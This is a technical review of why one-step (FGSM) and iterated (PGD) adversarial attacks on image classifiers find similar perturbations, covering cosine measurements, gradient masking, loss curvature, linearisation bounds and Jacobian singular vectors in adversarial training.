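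The three FGSM-trained networks differ more than their similar set-ups would suggest. Differences in the PGD settings probably explain some of this, and timing may explain more. Pan found that the cosine begins to fall 200 to 300 batches before accuracy does. An epoch of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 has about 390 batches, so the count by Golgooni and colleagues, taken over the epoch before the collapse, may include part of that decline. A cosine of 0.65 to 0.82 is a fair summary for healthy networks of this kind, though the second decimal means little.

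FGSM training and PGD training also give almost the same cosine in the measurements by Gomes, 0.70 and 0.72. As long as one-step training works, one-step and PGD perturbations are about as similar on the resulting network as on a PGD-trained one. The networks were similarly robust, with 26.0% and 27.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Undefended networks

After ordinary training, the two attacks produce much less similar perturbations. The cosine between them was only 0.06 on the ResNet-18 that Gomes trained for 100 epochs, and 0.07 on a wider network. This difference affected the attacks' success, with the ResNet-18 keeping 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. After only 20 epochs of ordinary training, the cosine was 0.29, and FGSM alone reduced accuracy to 3%.

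Earlier work on ImageNet networks found similar values. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared perturbations of Inception v3 inputs from a one-step attack, aimed at the class with the lowest predicted probability, and an iterated attack. The average cosine between the perturbations was 0.13 after ordinary training and 0.02 in a version of the network that had received one-step training. An Inception v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 coordinates, so cosines between random perturbations have a standard deviation of only about 0.002. A cosine of 0.13 is therefore far above chance, although more than 40% of the signs would still differ.

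Tramèr and colleagues also compared the losses on 1,000 random test images, using an iterated attack to approximate the unknown optimum. They write that the one-step attack came "within 19% of the optimum loss" on the ordinary network. They describe the change to 7% after one-step training as a drop in the approximation ratio and a sign that the attack had become worse. The figures must therefore mean that the one-step attack reached 19% and then 7% of the iterated attack's loss, not that it fell 19% and then 7% short. Even 19% is very low compared with the 95% or more that follows from the results of Andriushchenko and Flammarion. The networks, datasets and attack goals differ, but the direction of the difference agrees with the cosines.

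Two perturbations can have a low cosine and still share a component. Suppose each consists of a shared pattern and a remainder of its own, and the remainders are unrelated and equally long. The cosine then equals the shared pattern's fraction of the squared length, so a pattern that accounts for a tenth of it gives a cosine of 0.1. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) tests this idea by averaging an attack's perturbations of an image over several networks, so that the remainders largely cancel. On ImageNet pictures, the averaged perturbations from different attacks had cosines between 0.43 and 0.64. These cosines cover only pixels in the contour of the depicted object, and no attack on a single network would produce the averaged perturbation. The result supports a common component across attacks, but the cosines for individual networks remain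 0.06 and 0.13.

### PGD compared with itself

The restart experiment of Mądry and colleagues seems to be evidence against similarity. Its many PGD runs reached nearly equal losses, but the angles between the resulting perturbations were close to 90°. Along a straight line between two of these maxima, the loss fell in the middle but remained considerably higher than at a random point of the ball. Some perturbations had a negative inner product with the loss gradient at the original image, so they would have lowered the loss if it were linear.

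Mądry and colleagues also saw the correlation with the gradient weaken as the budget grew. The cosines in Gomes also fell at a larger budget. For the network trained with PGD at 8/255, the cosine dropped from 0.72 to 0.58 when both attacks used a budget of 16/255.

Comparing these restarts shows how similar PGD runs are to each other, not how similar PGD is to FGSM. FGSM shares its first gradient with a PGD run that starts from the original image, while two random restarts share no gradients. The two comparisons still constrain each other, because the angle between two perturbations is at most the sum of their angles to a third. A cosine of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of about 35°, so two PGD perturbations that each have that cosine with FGSM are at most 70° apart, and the cosine between them is at least 0.34. Two restarts can be at right angles only if at least one of them has a cosine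 with FGSM of about 0.71 or less. The figures from Pan and from Mądry and colleagues therefore cannot both hold for the same image, network and PGD settings.

The distances that Mądry and colleagues measured between perturbations were close to those between random points of the ball, whose expected squared distance is $\tfrac{2}{3}d\varepsilon^2$. The squared distance between two perturbations at right angles is the sum of their squared lengths, so the average squared length was about $\tfrac{1}{3}d\varepsilon^2$, a third of its value at a corner. Many coordinates must therefore have ended well inside the ball. A possible reason is that a sign step does not move a coordinate whose gradient is exactly zero, so part of the random starting noise survives and makes the runs look unrelated. This could easily happen on MNIST, where the digits have a large plain background, but the experiments do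 not show whether it did.

Restarts end much closer together on a robust CIFAR-10 network. In *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and attacked the first 100 test images ten times each, using 20 steps of 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their attack maximised the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one.

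The random starting points were 1.419 apart in Euclidean distance, almost exactly what the formula for random points predicts. The end points were 1.152 apart. If these lie at corners, their average cosine is

$$1 - \frac{1.152^2}{2 \times 3072 \times (8/255)^2} \approx 0.78,$$

and it is lower if many coordinates finish inside the ball. In either case the runs converged in pixel space. In logit space they moved apart, from an average distance of 0.376 at the start to 0.572 at the end.

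No study seems to have compared PGD perturbations with both FGSM perturbations and those from a second PGD run on the same network. The closest available figures are the 0.78 between PGD restarts and the 0.72 that Gomes found between FGSM and PGD, both for CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD. If these figures are comparable, an FGSM perturbation is almost as similar to a PGD perturbation as one from a second PGD run would be, and most of the difference between the two attacks also occurs between PGD runs. This is only a plausible reading, because the two experiments used different losses and numbers of steps, and the 0.78 depends on the assumption about corners.

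Tashiro and colleagues also give a reason for caution about the concentrated losses. Random starts differ in their pixels, but a robust network gives them nearly the same logits, so the runs may all move toward similar maxima. Tashiro and colleagues instead chose starting points that differ in the output. Before PGD begins, their attack picks a random weighting of the logits and takes two steps of size ε that increase the weighted sum. The end points were only 13% further apart in pixels than with random starts, but 91% further apart in logits.

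The more varied runs found more adversarial examples. With 20 restarts, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 46.03% with ordinary random starts and 44.32% with the new ones. For a defence called Feature Scatter, the new starts lowered accuracy from 56.49% to 39.52%. So when many random restarts reach nearly equal losses, that is weaker evidence that no higher maximum exists than the number of restarts suggests, especially in a network that masks its gradients.

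### The cosine as a diagnostic

Gomes proposes the FGSM–PGD cosine as a low-compute test for gradient masking. With ten-step PGD, it needs eleven gradient passes per image, far fewer than AutoAttack. Gomes reasons that if the gradient at the image points in a very different direction from the one PGD finds, a one-step attack will fail even though adversarial examples exist.

Among eleven published defences, the test correctly flagged two, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. Their cosines were 0.48 and 0.45, while the other nine had cosines between 0.65 and 0.77. These two defences kept 71.5% and 76.0% accuracy under FGSM, but only 39.0% each under AutoAttack. An FGSM-trained network whose robustness had collapsed had a cosine of 0.07, with 73.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

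But an undefended network has the same low cosine as the collapsed one, even though it has no defence that could be hiding its gradients. A low cosine shows that one step is a poor guide to the iterated attack, but explaining why requires knowing the network's history and its accuracy under both attacks. Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture, so a tester first needs a reference value from a robust network with the same architecture.

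A high cosine doesn't prove that a network is robust either. Gomes trained three networks with a penalty on the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its input. Their cosines were 0.58, 0.64 and 0.67, but their accuracy under AutoAttack was only 4%, 6% and 10%. One of the published defences had a similar cosine, 0.65, but its accuracy was 56.5%. In the penalised networks, the gradient gives the attacker a useful direction, and the attack succeeds. The cosine is better evidence of whether FGSM overestimates a network's robustness than of how robust the network is.

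Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, reports a case in which the more robust of two networks had the lower alignment, measured as the cosine between input gradients at successive PGD steps. This measure compares gradients within one run, not the perturbations of two attacks. Durgule trained two copies of a network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One copy was trained with PGD at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. At the first step of an attack with budget 0.1, the average cosine over 3,000 correctly classified images was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2.

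Durgule compares these values with accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, but those come from attacks with a budget of 0.2, which the first network was not trained on. At the budget where the gradients were compared, the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. Despite the large difference in alignment, the two networks were almost equally robust, and the one with low alignment did slightly better. A network can therefore withstand PGD without well-aligned gradients at the start of the attack.

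The second network may be less robust than it looks. Durgule tested it only with 20-step PGD and three restarts, leaving AutoAttack to future work. The network's gradients are poorly aligned, and PGD may miss adversarial examples under that condition, as it did with Feature Scatter. The networks in Gomes also show the opposite pattern, since training at the larger budget raised the FGSM–PGD cosine from 0.72 to 0.79. An attack that does not use gradients, such as Square Attack, would show whether the second network's 75.26% is too high.

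## Why do the two attacks often find similar perturbations?

Suppose that no coordinate of the input gradient changes sign anywhere in the ε-ball. PGD from a zero start then adds the same α · sign(g) at every step, so the perturbation moves in a straight line towards the FGSM corner. It arrives once the number of steps times α reaches ε, and the projection keeps it there. A random start may need more steps, but the perturbation ends in the same place. This corner also maximizes the loss over the ball, because moving any coordinate towards its FGSM value never lowers the loss.

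This condition is weaker than linearity, since the gradient may change in size as long as its signs stay the same. For example, the loss in logistic regression is curved, but its gradient is always a multiple of the same weight vector, so FGSM and PGD find the same perturbation.

The two attacks find the same perturbation if the signs of the loss gradient stay constant along the line from the original input to the FGSM example. PGD started from zero perturbation then computes gradients only at points on that line, so the signs can change elsewhere without affecting the result. But if they do, both attacks may stop at a corner of the allowed region that doesn't maximize the loss.

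Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, single out the same line. They argue that the two directions become identical as the curvature along the FGSM direction approaches zero, and they support this with a sketch and training curves, not a proof. Their measure of curvature compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at the FGSM point:

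$$R = \left\| \nabla_x L(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)) - \nabla_x L(x) \right\|_2.$$

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $R$ stayed small throughout PGD training and rose sharply when one-step training failed. It is a reasonable warning sign, but it measures only how much the gradient changed. For example, $R$ is large when the gradient doubles in length without changing direction, even though none of its signs flip.

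### When a sign flips

For a smooth loss, the Hessian $H$ describes how the gradient changes. It is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, and its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope in coordinate $i$ changes as coordinate $j$ moves. To first order,

$$\nabla_x L(x+\delta) \approx g + H\delta.$$

The gradient of coordinate $i$ therefore changes sign only where $(H\delta)_i$ opposes $g_i$ and is larger in size.

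Halving δ halves $H\delta$ but leaves $g$ unchanged. So for any smooth loss whose gradient has no zero coordinates, the attacks coincide exactly when the budget is small enough. In the two-coordinate example with $h = 0.5$, they coincide whenever ε is below 0.4, because the second slope starts at 0.2 and can fall by less than 0.2, so it stays positive.

At a larger budget, the coordinates with small gradients tend to flip sign first, since a small change in the gradient is enough to reverse them. This fits the count by Golgooni and colleagues, in which the attacks disagreed much more often where the gradient was small. These coordinates also affect the loss least. If the coordinates of $g$ follow a normal distribution, the smallest 20% in magnitude contribute only about 3% of the ℓ1 norm, which sets FGSM's gain on the linearised loss. Flipping all of them would lower the cosine between the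 two perturbations from 1 to 0.6 but reduce that gain by only about 6%.

PGD, of course, flips a coordinate because doing so raises the real loss. How much it raises the loss depends on how far the slope has moved past zero. If coordinate $i$ has no curvature of its own ($H_{ii} = 0$), the slope along it is constant while the other coordinates stay fixed. Moving it from one side of the ball to the other then adds

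$$2\varepsilon\,\big(|(H\delta)_i| - |g_i|\big)$$

to a quadratic loss, where δ is the FGSM perturbation and $i$ is a coordinate whose sign has flipped there. A coordinate that has only just passed the threshold adds almost nothing. PGD can thus end up with many different signs and hardly any more loss. This may explain why Andriushchenko and Flammarion found nearly equal losses on an FGSM-trained network, although the cosines on comparable networks were well below 1.

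### How much loss one step can miss

A guarantee about the loss doesn't need to mention signs at all. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss departs from its linear approximation at the worst point of the ball:

$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g^\top\delta \right|.$$

If γ is small, FGSM cannot be far from the maximum. Let $\delta^*$ be the true maximiser and $\delta_F$ the FGSM perturbation. Then

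$$\begin{aligned}
L(x+\delta^*) &\le L(x) + g^\top\delta^* + \gamma \\
&\le L(x) + g^\top\delta_F + \gamma \\
&\le L(x+\delta_F) + 2\gamma.
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines use the definition of γ. The second holds because FGSM maximizes the linear approximation over the ball. PGD's loss is at most the maximum over the ball, so it can exceed FGSM's loss by at most 2γ, however many steps and restarts PGD uses.

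The two-coordinate example with $h = 0.5$ and ε = 1 satisfies this bound. Its linear approximation omits only the term $-0.5\,\delta_1\delta_2$, whose magnitude is at most 0.5, reached at the corners. So γ = 0.5 and the bound on the gap is 1, while the actual gap is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6.

For a quadratic loss, the linearisation error is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Scaling δ by a factor $c$ scales this error by $c^2$, so γ grows in proportion to ε², while FGSM's gain on the linearised loss, $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, grows in proportion to ε. Halving the budget therefore halves the possible shortfall relative to the gain. In the example, reducing the budget to 0.5 lowers the bound from 1 to 0.25 and the actual gap from 0.6 to 0.05.

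A small γ guarantees that FGSM does well, but a large γ doesn't mean that it does badly. Logistic regression, for example, has a positive γ and no gap. Finding γ requires maximising over the ball, which is about as hard as the attacker's problem. Qin and colleagues approximate it with 50 gradient steps, so their measured values could be too low and don't certify anything about a particular image.

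The linearisation error depends on a perturbation's Euclidean length as well as its largest coordinate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took corner perturbations at 8/255 and set varying shares of their coordinates to zero, which shortens them without changing their ℓ∞ size. Averaged over 512 CIFAR-10 test images, the error depended strongly on length. It was also much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random corners, after both ordinary and PGD training. So a loss that looks nearly linear at random points of the ball can be considerably less linear in the direction of the attack.

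### Random networks start out nearly linear

At the start of training, when a network's weights are random, the loss is already fairly close to linear within the usual perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this linearity with gradient alignment, the mean cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point in its ε-ball. Gradient alignment equals 1 for a linear loss, and in their experiments it correlated very highly with the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations.

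They prove a lower bound for a network with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters to every patch of the image. With many patches and filters, Gaussian weights and no biases, the alignment is at least

$$\max\left\{\,1 - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{w,z}\left[e^{-\langle w/\|w\|_2,\,z\rangle^2/\varepsilon^2}\right]^{1/2},\;\; 0.5\right\},$$

where $z$ is an image patch with uniformly random pixel values and $w$ is a filter.

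The 0.5 comes from the probability that a ReLU active at the image, meaning that its input is positive, is still active at the random point. The input gradient adds up one term for every filter and patch where the ReLU is active. The output weights have random signs, so the products between different filters average out, leaving essentially this probability. It is at least 0.5 because the noise is as likely to push the ReLU's input up as down.

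That argument holds for even the largest budgets, so 0.5 is a very pessimistic bound for small ones. If the noise is small compared with a typical filter response, it rarely switches a unit off, and the first expression approaches 1. In simulations with 3 × 3 colour patches, the alignment and its bounds stayed between 0.7 and 1 for budgets up to 0.1, more than three times 8/255. The lemma does not cover deep networks or real photographs, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of 0.85 in a ResNet-18 at initialisation.

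We can roughly convert these alignments into cosines between perturbations. If the coordinates of two gradients behave like normal variables with correlation ρ, a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of them have opposite signs. An alignment of 0.85 then means that about 18% of the signs differ, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.65 between the two sign vectors. Just before its robustness collapsed, the FGSM-trained ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.95. At that alignment, about 10% of the signs would differ and the cosine would be 0.80, close to the 0.82 that Pan found. The match may be partly luck, because alignment compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at one random point, while PGD uses gradients along a path.

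Theory also supports near-linearity for random two-layer networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies a network whose input has dimension $d$ and length $\sqrt{d}$, and whose single output gives the predicted class by its sign. With high probability, the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, while for smooth activations the curvature in any direction is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors.

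Changing the prediction therefore takes a step of length about 1. The gradient changes by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ over that distance, so the network is almost linear there and a single step along the gradient changes the sign of the output. For $d = 3{,}072$, the step is about 2% of the length of the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) contains a similar result for two-layer networks, in which the perturbation also becomes negligible relative to the input as the dimension grows.

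These theorems don't quite cover an ℓ∞ attack. Bubeck and colleagues show that the gradient is stable over distances that become negligible compared with $\sqrt{d}$ as the dimension $d$ grows. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from the center, which is the same fraction of $\sqrt{d}$ in every dimension. That fraction is small when $\varepsilon$ is a few per cent, so the result is suggestive, but it proves nothing about the whole ball. The result also doesn't apply to trained networks, because their weights are no longer independent.

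### Adversarial training flattens the loss

Ordinary training does not preserve this near-linearity well enough for the attacks to stay similar, so their perturbations have low cosine similarity on undefended networks. Adversarial training, when it works, makes the loss flatter.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, isolated this effect by starting from an ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They trained it for 20 more epochs on images from DeepFool, an iterated attack that looks for a small perturbation across the nearest class boundary. At 100 random test images, they estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian, each of which gives the curvature in one direction. The ordinary network had a few directions of very high curvature, and the extra training reduced them strongly. The gap between the attacks nearly closed as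 well. At a budget of 4/255, the accuracies were:

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

A twenty-step projected gradient attack lowered accuracy by 37.8 points more than FGSM did on the first network, but by only 4.1 points more on the second, robust network. The robust network is therefore easier to attack well, because a more elaborate method gains the attacker little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this implication somewhat paradoxical.

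A quadratic model of the loss suggests why robustness and flatness go together. Let $c$ be the increase in loss that produces an error and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the gradient points in the direction of that largest curvature, the shortest perturbation in Euclidean length that produces an error has length

$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right).$$

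With $\|g\|_2 = c = 1$, this length is close to 1 when ν is close to 0, and 0.5 when ν = 4. So if two networks have the same loss and gradient at an image, but the loss of one has ν close to 0 and the loss of the other is more curved, with ν = 4, the second network fails at about half the distance. Training that keeps the loss low throughout the ball therefore has to limit the curvature as well as the gradient.

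This is in tension with the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that too much linearity causes adversarial examples, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note. But the two claims concern different quantities in the formula, the slope $\|g\|_2$ and the curvature ν, and increasing either one shortens the distance. A nearly linear network is robust if its slope is gentle and very easy to fool if its slope is steep, as it is in the random networks of Bubeck and colleagues. In both cases, a one-step attack does about as well as a multi-step attack.

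The curvature that remains after adversarial training also makes the two attacks differ less than its size suggests. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature on 1,000 test images. It was 0.43 before the fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. If the cosine were 1 and the other eigenvalues were negligible, $H\delta$ would be a multiple of $g$ for every $\delta$. Moving towards the FGSM corner would then lengthen the gradient without flipping any signs, as in logistic regression. With a cosine of 0.90, this is only approximately true.

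Qin and colleagues measured linearity by training wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of PGD and tracking γ on the training images. With four or more steps, γ was on the order of 0.1. FGSM then comes within about 0.2 of the maximum loss, a small gap compared with the loss of 2.3 from assigning equal probability to all ten classes. With one or two steps, γ was on the order of 10, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

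Robustness split the same way. Under Qin and colleagues' strongest attack, accuracy was 0.0% after training with one or two steps and between 45.9% and 46.1% after training with more. Training flattens the loss only while the attack it uses still finds close to the maximum loss. The number of steps isn't the only factor, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust ResNet-18 with two steps at the same budget but with a different training set-up.

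Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained much of the robustness of adversarial training by penalising curvature directly, without training on adversarial images. This suggests that flatness contributes to robustness and is not just a by-product of it.

### ReLU networks have no useful Hessian

The Hessian argument assumes a smooth loss, but most of the networks in these experiments use ReLUs. A ReLU network is linear within each of its many regions, so the second derivatives of its logits are zero inside a region and don't exist at the boundaries. The loss still has some curvature inside a region because cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits. But the Hessian at an image doesn't capture the changes in slope when units switch on or off, and an attack can cross many of these boundaries.

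These kinks also alter how γ grows. On a straight path with a single kink at distance $t$, where the slope changes by $c$, the linearisation error is zero up to $t$ and then grows linearly with the distance $r$, as $c(r - t)$, rather than quadratically. If the path instead has a kink of the same size after every short interval $s$, the slope has changed by about $cr/s$ at distance $r$, and the error is about $cr^2/(2s)$. The ε² rule therefore holds approximately when the path crosses many small kinks that bend the loss the same way. If some bend it up and others down, they partly cancel and the loss stays closer to linear.

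Experiments suggest that a linear approximation of a network often works well beyond the region around an input where the network is exactly linear. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2020) cites a finding by Etmann and colleagues that this region did not extend to the nearest decision boundary, but the linear approximation was still good over that distance.

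Researchers have dealt with the missing Hessian in several ways. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare gradients a finite distance apart,

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h},$$

and deliberately keep $h$ from becoming very small, since an attack depends on how the gradient varies across the ball and not on its behaviour at one point. Qin and colleagues replace the ReLU with softplus, $\log(1 + e^x)$, a smooth function of nearly the same shape. For their ReLU theorem, Bubeck and colleagues bound the difference between gradients at separate points, with extra work at very short distances, where a single kink can change the gradient abruptly.

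The results on the two attacks need only small changes for ReLU networks. The 2γ bound uses only loss values and one gradient, so it holds wherever that gradient exists. In the sign-flip condition, replacing $H\delta$ with the actual gradient difference $\nabla_x L(x+\delta) - \nabla_x L(x)$ makes the condition exact.

Any such measurement depends on which points are compared. Gradient alignment uses random points, where the loss tends to be closer to linear than along the attack. Durgule uses the cosine between successive PGD gradients, which is measured along the attack but can miss a gradual turn. If the gradient turns by 10° at each of nine steps, every successive cosine is 0.98, but the last gradient may be at right angles to the first. Comparing each gradient with the one at the original image would avoid this problem.

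### The same attacks on different weights

Pan provides the clearest evidence that the similarity depends on the network. During one run of FGSM training, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and ten-step PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00 between two checkpoints 100 batches apart. Only the weights changed between these checkpoints, while the attacks, budget, architecture and data stayed the same.

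The similarity also depends on the perturbation budget, even when the weights don't change. Doubling the budget on the PGD-trained network in Gomes lowered the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, as expected from the sign-flip condition. A developer who changes the network or the budget therefore has to measure the similarity again.

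## Which directions do the perturbations share?

An attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image in 3,072 independent directions, but the cross-entropy loss depends on the image only through ten logits. This limits where the input gradient can point.

Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits, a matrix with ten rows and 3,072 columns, whose row $i$ is the input gradient of logit $i$. In the formula that Croce and Hein write out for cross-entropy, the correct class's row has weight $p_y - 1$ and every other row has weight $p_i$. As a vector, these weights are $p - e_y$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so

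$$\nabla_x L = J^\top (p - e_y).$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the weights add up to 0, and we can eliminate the weight of the correct class:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right).$$

That leaves one difference vector for each rival class. With $K$ classes and $J$ fixed, the gradients for all labels and all probabilities lie in a subspace of at most $K - 1$ dimensions. On CIFAR-10, that is at most 9 of 3,072 dimensions, and a random direction has on average only 0.3% of its squared length in a subspace of that size.

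With two classes there is a single difference vector, so linear logits keep the gradient's direction fixed, as in logistic regression.

With three or more classes, the gradient can turn even if the logits are linear, because the probabilities shift between the rivals. Suppose an input has two coordinates, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, class A 0.2 and class B 0.1. Relative to the correct logit, let A's logit change by $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ and B's by $4\delta_1 - \delta_2$. The gradient at zero is

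$$0.2 \cdot (1, 1) + 0.1 \cdot (4, -1) = (0.6,\; 0.1),$$

so FGSM with ε = 1 moves to (1, 1). PGD with steps of 0.5 gets there in two steps. By then B has overtaken A, which makes the second component of the gradient negative, and four more steps take PGD to (1, −1). The loss there is 3.11, compared with 1.79 at (1, 1). The Jacobian was constant throughout.

### Signs, noise and a changing Jacobian

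The perturbation usually lies partly outside this subspace, because FGSM uses the signs of the gradient. If the entries of $J$ behave like jointly normal variables, the cosine between $g$ and $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. The component along the gradient then accounts for about 64% of the perturbation's squared length, and nearly all the rest lies outside the subspace. Vectors in a nine-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space can have at most about $4 \times 10^{23}$ sign patterns, so for a fixed $J$, FGSM can still reach only a tiny fraction of the $2^{3072}$ corners.

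A random start adds noise that lies almost entirely outside the subspace, and clipping individual coordinates also moves the perturbation out of it. An ℓ2 attack from a zero start can stay inside if no pixel reaches the end of its range and $J$ stays constant, because the attack steps along the gradient and its projection only rescales the perturbation.

In a real network $J$ changes as the image moves, so each PGD step has its own nine-dimensional subspace. Ten steps could span 90 dimensions, which is still only 3% of the total. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument to show that each gradient lies in a space with no more dimensions than there are classes. The paper presents this as a proof that perturbations are inherently low-rank, but the argument omits the sign step and covers one Jacobian at a time, so it doesn't establish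 that different images share a subspace. On CIFAR-10, the Jacobians of 342 images could together span the whole input space.

### Iterated attacks and the power method

Within the row space of $J$, some directions affect the logits more than others. The singular value decomposition ranks them:

$$J = \sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top.$$

The right singular vectors $v_r$ are perpendicular directions in input space, and the left singular vectors $u_r$ are perpendicular directions in logit space. A move of length $t$ along $v_r$ changes the logits by $t\sigma_r$ along $u_r$. The dominant right singular vector $v_1$ has the largest singular value, so a move of a given Euclidean length changes the logits most when it is along $v_1$.

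The power method finds $v_1$ without computing the whole decomposition. It starts from a random $v$ and repeats

$$u \leftarrow \frac{Jv}{\|Jv\|_2}, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{J^\top u}{\|J^\top u\|_2}.$$

Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along $v_r$ by $\sigma_r^2$ before rescaling, so the component with the largest $\sigma_r$ gradually grows relative to the others. If $v$ starts with equal components along $v_1$ and $v_2$ and none along the others, and $\sigma_1$ is twice $\sigma_2$, the cosine between $v$ and $v_1$ is 0.97 after one round. If $\sigma_1$ is only 1.2 times $\sigma_2$, the cosine is 0.82 after one round and more than 0.999 after ten.

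*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) shows that an iterated attack can perform exactly this calculation. Suppose the attack maximises the Euclidean distance between the perturbed and original logits. If $J$ is constant, that distance is $\|J\delta\|_2$ and its gradient is $J^\top J\delta / \|J\delta\|_2$. After a very long step along this gradient, the previous $\delta$ is negligible, and the ℓ2 projection scales the result to length $\varepsilon$. The forward pass multiplies by $J$ and the backward pass by $J^\top$, so each iteration is one round of the power method.

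Under an ℓ∞ budget, the sign function replaces the rescaling:

$$\delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(J^\top J \delta).$$

This iteration searches for the corner that changes the logits most. Finding that corner is NP-hard, so the iteration may end at a worse one.

Roth and colleagues prove that PGD training is equivalent to penalising an operator norm of $J$ (the most that $J$ can stretch a perturbation of a given size) if the whole ε-ball lies in one linear region of a ReLU network, the step size goes to infinity, and the attack maximises a distance between logits.

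The assumption of a single linear region is unrealistic at ordinary budgets, but the equivalence holds approximately if $J$ is nearly constant. Roth and colleagues found experimentally that this was a good approximation for adversarially trained networks up to the training budget. The assumption of an infinite step size also seems harmless, since when they trained networks with increasingly large steps, robustness rose at first and then stayed level even at very large step sizes.

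The choice of loss matters much more. If two logits have input gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1), the power method finds the dominant right singular vector, (1, 0). Moving along this vector raises both logits equally, so the prediction stays the same. The cross-entropy gradient is a multiple of the difference between the two input gradients, (0, 2), which is perpendicular to (1, 0) at every step. An attack on the cross-entropy loss would therefore never move towards the dominant singular vector.

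A first-order expansion shows how much of the power method survives under cross-entropy. With $J$ constant,

$$\nabla_x L(x+\delta) \approx J^\top(p - e_y) + J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J\delta.$$

FGSM uses only the first term. The second term multiplies δ by $J$ and later by $J^\top$, as the power method does, but the matrix between them cancels any change that raises all logits equally. PGD therefore resembles a weighted power method with a constant vector added at every step, and the resemblance increases as the second term grows.

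The matrix in the second term is also the Hessian of the loss when $J$ is constant, and it lies in the same nine-dimensional subspace as the gradient. This affects how we read the cosines that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature. Two unrelated directions in nine dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.3 in size, compared with 0.02 in the full input space. Their 0.43 for the ordinary network may therefore be only slightly above chance, while the 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning is well above it. (Kinks in a ReLU network can add curvature outside this subspace, so the comparison is rough.)

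### Measured alignment with singular vectors

Since the theorem does not cover cross-entropy, the alignment has to be measured. Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ten PGD steps on the cross-entropy loss. They then compared the perturbations with all the singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian. After both ordinary and adversarial training, the perturbations aligned strongly with the dominant vectors and progressively less with lower-ranked ones. This pattern did not appear when the perturbations were compared with the singular vectors of a random network.

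They also compared perturbations with the dominant singular vector of the logits' Jacobian across 2,000 test images. The two were less aligned at larger budgets, and they attribute this to the increasing departure from linearity. Alignment was greater after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

Roth and colleagues also tested whether the dominant direction matters for robustness. Instead of training on adversarial images, they penalised the largest singular value of $J$ at each training image. Their network was as robust to ℓ2 attacks as a PGD-trained one, and its clean accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 83.6% for the PGD-trained network. An older penalty, which limits the singular values of each layer's weights regardless of the data, gave little robustness. These comparisons used PGD attacks, so they don't rule out a weakness to other attacks, but they support the idea that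 PGD training works largely by reducing the network's sensitivity along the dominant directions near the data.

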